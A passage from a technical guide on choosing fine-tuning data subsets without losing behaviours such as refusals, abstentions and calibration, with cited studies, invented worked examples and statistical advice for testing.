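Diverse fine-tuning data may help calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant data did. It attributes this to Alpaca's many similar instructions and predicts that larger, more diverse data would help. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote them and how, so the comparison doesn't isolate diversity. Calibration usually got worse with more training steps, which is another risk of making many passes over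 a small subset.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) offer a theoretical reason. Both treat test questions as a different kind of data from the fine-tuning set. The second argues that accuracy and calibration can improve together when the features a model computes for its prompts depend less on each other, and that fine-tuning tends to make these features less diverse. Diverse training examples might counteract this, but neither paper's argument shows that they do.

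Research on image classifiers has come closer to answering the question but has not quite done so. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) improved calibration by removing images that the model gave low confidence over several passes, so it selected data by confidence rather than coverage. Tata, Gudur and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse effect in *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?* and found that calibrating a model helped it choose better training subsets.

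By removing responses to which the model gives low probability, the pruning rule would exclude many unfamiliar facts, which should reduce hallucination. But if the model tends to guess instead of abstaining, it will also give "I don't know" a low probability, and the rule would remove the examples that could teach it to abstain.

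## Keeping the behaviours and testing for them

The selection methods described so far choose examples by their text, their gradients or a quality score. To keep a behaviour on purpose, a developer has to record which examples show it and make the selection program use that record. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label every response by what it does.
2. Set a floor for each behaviour, which is the smallest number of examples of it that the subset must contain.
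3. Select for coverage within each label separately.
4. Keep contrasting prompts together, such as a harmful request and a harmless one that looks like it.
5. Compare the share of each label before and after every filter.

None of the studies described here tested the whole procedure, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

### Labelling the responses

Useful labels include "complies", "hedges", "abstains", "asks for a missing detail" and "refuses". Refusals also need a label for whether they were correct, because a minimum quota that counts mistaken refusals would keep them in the training data.

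Matching opening phrases is a quick but crude way to detect refusals. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) classifies a response as a refusal if it begins with a set phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". None of the phrases it lists would match the earlier refusal about red berries, which begins "I can't".

A language model that reads each response should do better. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and tried to find the bad half. The 6,000 examples that a language model scored highest included 97.3% of the bad ones. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, found 76.4% and needed much less compute. The test was easy because half the data was bad and all the bad examples were about finance.

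Rare behaviours are harder to label accurately. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 600 refusals, and a classifier finds 95% of them but also labels 1% of the other responses as refusals. It labels 570 refusals correctly and 994 other responses wrongly, so only 36% of the examples it labels as refusals are real ones. A floor of 150 filled from these labels would contain about 55 real refusals.

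The developer should therefore read every example with a rare label before using it. At 30 seconds each, the 1,564 examples here would take about 13 hours. The 30 refusals that the classifier missed are harder to find, since a random sample of 500 from the remaining 98,436 would probably contain none. The developer is more likely to find them by reading examples that scored just below the classifier's cutoff and examples whose prompts resemble those of known refusals.

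Abstentions need another check, because the right response depends on whether the model can answer the question. The developer can sample several answers to each question from the model they plan to train. If the answers to a question are usually correct, its "I don't know" example shouldn't count towards the floor.

### Setting the floors

A simple minimum for each behaviour is its share of the original pool. If 600 of 100,000 examples are refusals, a selection of 5,000 should include at least 30. But the earlier experiments with added safety data suggest that 30 refusals may be too few to have much effect if the absolute number matters more than the share.

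Other studies suggest that hundreds of well-chosen examples can be enough. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 selected safety examples made models about as safe as training on all 40,000. Similar results took 5,616 examples when a language model chose them and 21,566 when they were chosen by keywords. *DataRx* (2026), which reviews ways of choosing safety data, describes STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples chosen from 530,000 harmful instructions. These sets consist entirely of safety data, so they give only a rough idea of how many refusals a mixed subset needs.

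There is better evidence that refusals need a floor at all. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples from its public SFT data. They scored every example for how much it seemed to contribute to each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this was no more effective than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusals, but adding the examples that scored highest for refusal did.

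Rosser and Lee started from a model that had not yet been through SFT, so a chat model that already refuses would probably depend less on these examples. Rosser and Lee didn't test abstention, and there is no comparable evidence for choosing its floor, so any number is a guess until the developer has tested it.

### Selecting within labels and keeping pairs

Once the labels separate refusals from other responses, the developer can embed refusals by their prompts alone. Prompt-only embedding was a poor default for the whole pool because it hid differences in behaviour, but among refusals the request is usually the part worth varying. It also prevents a shared stock sentence from making different requests look like copies. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, refusals spread over categories of harm worked better than random safety examples.

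Farthest-first traversal should run separately for each label. If it starts selecting answers with the chosen refusals already in its set, a refusal about poisonous plants covers nearby questions about ordinary gardening, and the program may never pick an answer to one of them.

Contrasting pairs need similar protection. For each refusal, the developer looks for the nearest prompts that received a helpful answer and checks whether one differs mainly in the detail that makes the request harmful. "How do I steal a car?" and the same question about a video game are such a pair. The developer gives both examples the same pair number, and every later filter keeps or drops them together, counting them as two examples. If the pool has no partner for an important refusal, the developer can write one.

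### Comparing shares after every filter

The following case uses invented numbers. It adds other behaviours to the 600 refusals from the earlier worked case, 155 of which remain after deduplication. "Lookalikes" are helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The selection step favours examples with high quality scores. The last column shows a subset built with the floors.

| Behaviour | Pool | After deduplication | After selection | With floors |
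|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate refusals | 600 (0.60%) | 155 (0.19%) | 6 (0.12%) | 150 (3.00%) |
| Lookalikes | 500 (0.50%) | 400 (0.50%) | 25 (0.50%) | 150 (3.00%) |
| Abstentions | 400 (0.40%) | 120 (0.15%) | 4 (0.08%) | 100 (2.00%) |
| Hedged answers | 2,000 (2.00%) | 1,700 (2.13%) | 90 (1.80%) | 100 (2.00%) |
| Other answers | 96,500 (96.50%) | 77,625 (97.03%) | 4,875 (97.50%) | 4,500 (90.00%) |
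| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Most of the loss happens in deduplication, which keeps 80% of the pool but only 26% of the refusals and 30% of the abstentions. Selection then reduces the refusals from 155 to 6, while a random draw would keep about 10. That shortfall could easily be chance, since a random draw would keep six or fewer about 15% of the time. When counts are this small, the developer should compare them with several random draws before concluding that a filter caused the loss.

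A floor of 150 would take nearly all of the 155 refusals left after deduplication. It is better to go back to the original 600 and deduplicate them by prompt. If they contain 420 distinct requests, the 150 can be chosen from 420 examples instead of 155.

The floors take up 500 places, a tenth of the budget, and raise refusals to five times their share of the pool. Including as many lookalikes as refusals should reduce the risk of over-refusal. A more cautious version would keep each behaviour at its share of the pool, with 30 refusals, 25 lookalikes, 20 abstentions and 100 hedged answers. Testing both versions would show whether the extra examples help.

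The comparison should include filters that seem unrelated to behaviour, such as a minimum length or a language check. A length filter can remove more refusals than the selection rule does.

### Evidence for grouping first

In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) grouped examples by task before using distance, with seven labels that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A small classifier trained on about 250 examples per label was right on 85% of 80 hand-labelled prompts, compared with 88% for GPT-4o.

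They gave each label a quota and split its examples into that many k-means clusters. From each cluster they took the example with the highest product of quality and difficulty. They dropped clusters whose best example scored poorly and filled those places with the best remaining examples from the same label.

They selected 100,000 of 707,000 examples this way and fine-tuned five models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. On average across the models and 13 benchmarks, the subset did better than random selection, DEITA and the full pool, although the full pool was better for two of the five models. With Mistral 7B, even 50,000 examples beat the full pool.

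This supports combining quotas, clusters and scores, but it doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The full method did better than ranking the whole pool by the same scores, but it added quotas and clusters at the same time. The method also didn't help when Mirza and colleagues made the pool very unbalanced by keeping two labels and only a small part of the other five. Random selection did slightly better than their subset of 25,000, even though that subset was much better balanced than the pool.

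Grouping by task doesn't ensure that refusals stay in the dataset, because a refusal to write malware and a working program both get the label "coding". In this method, a coding response without code scores at most 0.5 out of 1 for quality, so the refusal is unlikely to be the best example in its cluster. A developer who wants to keep refusals needs behaviour labels as well as task labels.

Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, tested setting a minimum number of examples per group. They used a 90,000-example subset of FLAN V2, a collection of 1,691 tasks. Their method selects at least five examples from each task that has that many, and more from tasks on which the model is less confident. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, using three seeds (random starting points for training). The table shows MMLU first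 and BBH second.

| Selection | 20,000 examples | 30,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.67 / 38.42 | 46.28 / 39.99 | 47.85 / 38.14 |
| K-center | 45.83 / 38.65 | 46.47 / 38.94 | 47.74 / 38.32 |
| Equal numbers per task | 45.83 / 39.02 | 46.25 / 39.63 | 48.63 / 41.10 |
| Least confident tasks only | 47.50 / 39.52 | 47.56 / 39.88 | 47.66 / 40.78 |
| Minimum of five, weighted by confidence | 47.88 / 39.96 | 48.34 / 41.04 | 48.46 / 40.86 |

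Training on all 90,000 examples scored 48.94 on MMLU and 40.02 on BBH.

Taking equal numbers of examples from each task barely changed MMLU scores compared with random selection until the budget reached 45,000 examples. Weighting tasks by the model's confidence helped more. At 20,000 examples, spending the whole budget on the tasks where the model was least confident gained 1.8 points over random selection on MMLU, and the full method gained 2.2. The full method beat this simpler rule by 0.1 to 1.2 points in all six comparisons, so covering every task probably helps a little.

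The pattern was similar on Dolly, which has only eight categories. With 3,000 examples, the weighted method scored 39.74 on MMLU, compared with 33.33 for random selection, 33.62 for equal numbers and 35.33 for the full pool.

The weights may partly measure response length, because Arabelly and colleagues compute confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's response. If every token has a probability of 99%, the product is 90% for ten tokens and 13% for 200. On Dolly, most of the budget went to open questions and brainstorming, where responses tend to be long. If the model already writes stock refusals, the formula would give them high confidence, so a group of them would get little more than its minimum.

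Neither study measured refusals or calibration. They show that a developer can group by label first without losing general ability, but not whether behaviour floors preserve the behaviours.

### Changing which duplicate survives

In older work on images and captions, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea during deduplication. Their method, *FairDeDup*, changes which member of a group of duplicates SemDeDup keeps. They wrote descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how well the images it has kept match each description. It then finds the description they match least and, from the next group of duplicates, keeps the image that matches that description best.

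Both methods were run ten times on images of people with demographic labels to see their effect on the data. The table shows the average share of each group that was in the minority or outside the most common category.

| Group | Before | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not labelled masculine | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% |
| Not labelled as lighter-skinned | 51.28% | 50.46% | 51.06% |
| Not labelled middle-aged | 44.74% | 43.62% | 44.06% |

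SemDeDup reduced every share by about one percentage point, and FairDeDup recovered 38% to 73% of the loss. These changes are far smaller than the loss of refusals in the invented example, perhaps because photographs of people in a minority group are less alike than stock refusals are.

Slyman and colleagues also trained image models on LAION-400M after removing half of it with either SemDeDup or FairDeDup. They measured how much better a model recognised people's occupations for one gender than for the other. In the worst occupation, the gap was 30.3 points with all the data, 34.6 with SemDeDup and 29.8 with FairDeDup. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people was larger with FairDeDup (7.5 points) than with SemDeDup (5.9) or all the data (6.3). Balancing many groups at once can therefore make the result worse for one of them.

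For fine-tuning data, behaviour labels could replace the descriptions. The simplest rule is to keep one example of each label from every group of duplicates, which would keep all three berry examples. FairDeDup balances only within clusters, so it can't correct the loss of examples from one group of people when k-means has put the two groups in different clusters. Setting a minimum number of examples per label across the whole subset avoids this problem.

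### Repairing the model instead

A developer can also try to correct the model after training. *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection* (Shubham, Sharma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes one such method. It first finds training examples responsible for failures on tests of truthfulness, stereotypes and ethics. It then selects a small, varied subset of these, using a determinantal point process to avoid near-copies. Finally, it changes the model's parameters to raise the loss on that subset, the reverse of ordinary training, while limiting the damage to performance on other text.

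Their abstract reports improvements of up to 21% on these tests, with at most a 1% change in perplexity. An earlier workshop version, *Trust, But Attribute*, reports improvements of up to 19% and a repair time of seconds, compared with hours for retraining. These are the best results, so typical gains are probably smaller.

This kind of repair suits a model that learned something harmful from its data, but is less suited to one trained on a subset that lost its refusals, because there may be no harmful examples to reverse. Adding refusals and training again is more direct. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) raises the loss on harmful inputs directly, which might work better here.

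Diversity may not matter much for choosing repair data either. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (Li and Wang, 2025) compared random selection, k-center and three other methods for making models less toxic. Random selection remained effective for larger or more robust models, though the largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters and all the models are now very old. Li and Wang also warn that methods that only try to cover the embedding space may miss examples that matter for behaviour.

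### The four-arm test

To find out whether floors work, a developer can train models on four sets of data, or "arms":

- the full pool
- a random subset
- a subset chosen for coverage
- a subset chosen for coverage, with floors

The three subsets should be the same size and use the same training settings. Comparing the coverage subset with the random one shows whether selecting for coverage harmed a behaviour. Comparing the two coverage subsets shows whether the floors helped. Training on the full pool shows how the model behaves without selection. A fifth training run, on a random subset with floors, is also useful. If it does as well as the coverage subset with floors, the developer doesn't need the coverage method.

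| Measure | Test material | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Knowledge, mathematics and code tests | Accuracy on each |
| Appropriate refusal | Unsafe prompts, such as those in *XSTest*, and the other kinds in CoCoNot | Share declined, by kind |
| Over-refusal | Harmless lookalikes | Share declined |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers | Expected calibration error and Brier score |
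| Abstention | *AbstentionBench*, plus answerable questions | Share of each on which the model abstains |

The developer should remove test prompts and close paraphrases of them from the pool before selecting examples. Otherwise, test questions could fill the minimum quota for lookalikes.

Small test sets will miss important changes. To compare two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts each model needs is about

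n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall in appropriate refusals from 90% to 85%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

*XSTest* has only 200 unsafe prompts, which is about enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 1,770 prompts.

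The formula treats the two models' prompts as separate samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can use a paired test, which uses only the prompts where the models differ. If the first model alone refuses 7% of the prompts and the second alone refuses 2%, the difference is still five percentage points, but about 280 prompts are enough.

Labelling errors further increase the number of prompts needed. If the classifier finds 95% of refusals and mislabels 3% of other responses as refusals, true refusal rates of 90% and 85% are measured as 85.8% and 81.2%. An unpaired test then needs about 1,020 prompts per model.

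More prompts don't make up for too few training runs. With one run per arm, even a perfect test can only show that two particular models differ, and the training seed may be the cause. Suppose refusal rates vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of two points, on top of the variation from using 680 prompts. Three runs per arm then give about a 50% chance of detecting a five-point fall, and five runs give about 80%. Each run should change the training seed, redraw the random subset and restart the clustering.

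With five runs per arm, the full pool accounts for 87% of the training, because each of its runs uses 20 times as much data as a subset run. Most developers could instead train on the full pool once or twice and use the saved compute for more subset runs.

They should also choose the main comparison before looking at the results. Three comparisons on each of five measures make 15 tests, and about one would reach significance by chance.

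### Diagnosing a bad result

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often even when the data contains refusals. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless-looking examples by how far they push a model's hidden states towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made models less safe, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples made them safer than they were before. Two subsets with the same refusals can therefore produce models with different refusal rates.

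| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests, and the subset has fewer refusals | Deduplication or a quality filter | Fill the floor from the original pool |
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests, but the floor is full | Ordinary examples that encourage compliance, or refusals of too few kinds of harm | Replace those examples, or spread the refusals more widely |
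| The model refuses more harmless requests | Too many stock refusals, or too few lookalikes | Use refusals that give reasons, and restore the missing pairs |
| The model abstains on questions it can answer | Abstentions written for a weaker model | Check them against the current model |
| The model invents answers to unanswerable questions | Lost abstentions, or many unfamiliar facts | Restore the floor, and replace answers the model doesn't know |
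| Calibration gets worse, but abstention doesn't | Too many passes over a small subset | Stop training earlier |
| Ability falls only when floors are in place | The floors use too much of the budget | Lower them or enlarge the budget |

Each of these causes is only a first guess. Changing one thing at a time and retesting is slow, but changing several at once would leave the cause unknown.

A behaviour can also be protected without changing the data. *Every Sample Counts* optimizes helpfulness with safety as a constraint during training. *SEAL* (Shen et al., 2025) instead trains a ranker that places safe, high-quality examples above unsafe or poor ones. Compared with random selection, it raised win rates by 8.5% and 9.7% on two models. SEAL mostly addresses harmful examples, so it may not help keep abstentions.

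### What floors cost

The most likely harm from floors is over-refusal. A floor raises a behaviour's share of the training data without changing how often users need it, so the model may apply the behaviour too widely. Floors can also interact. Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety refusals and then on knowledge refusals can suppress answers in general. A developer who raises the floors for both kinds of refusal should check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

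If the classifier labels cautious but helpful answers as refusals, those answers count towards the minimum number of refusals, and the audit shows enough of them even as real refusals disappear. Grading the trained model with the same classifier would hide the mistake again. Some responses also fit more than one label, such as an answer that declines half of a request and helps with the rest. Allowing several labels per response is more accurate than forcing a choice, although the shares will then add up to more than 100%.

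Floors can't protect a behaviour that nobody has labelled. A pool might contain a few hundred unlabelled examples in which the response corrects a false assumption, asks before deleting a file or keeps to a child's reading level. Rosser and Lee's results are somewhat reassuring. Their model kept behaviours such as bold formatting and presenting both sides of an issue even when they removed the examples that seemed most responsible for them, apparently because it had learned these behaviours before SFT. But they tested only seven behaviours, with 100 questions each, on one family of models.

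The best protection is to read some of what the filters removed. If a behaviour makes up 1% of the removed examples, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including it. For a behaviour that makes up 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, so the developer should also sample from small clusters that lost most of their examples.
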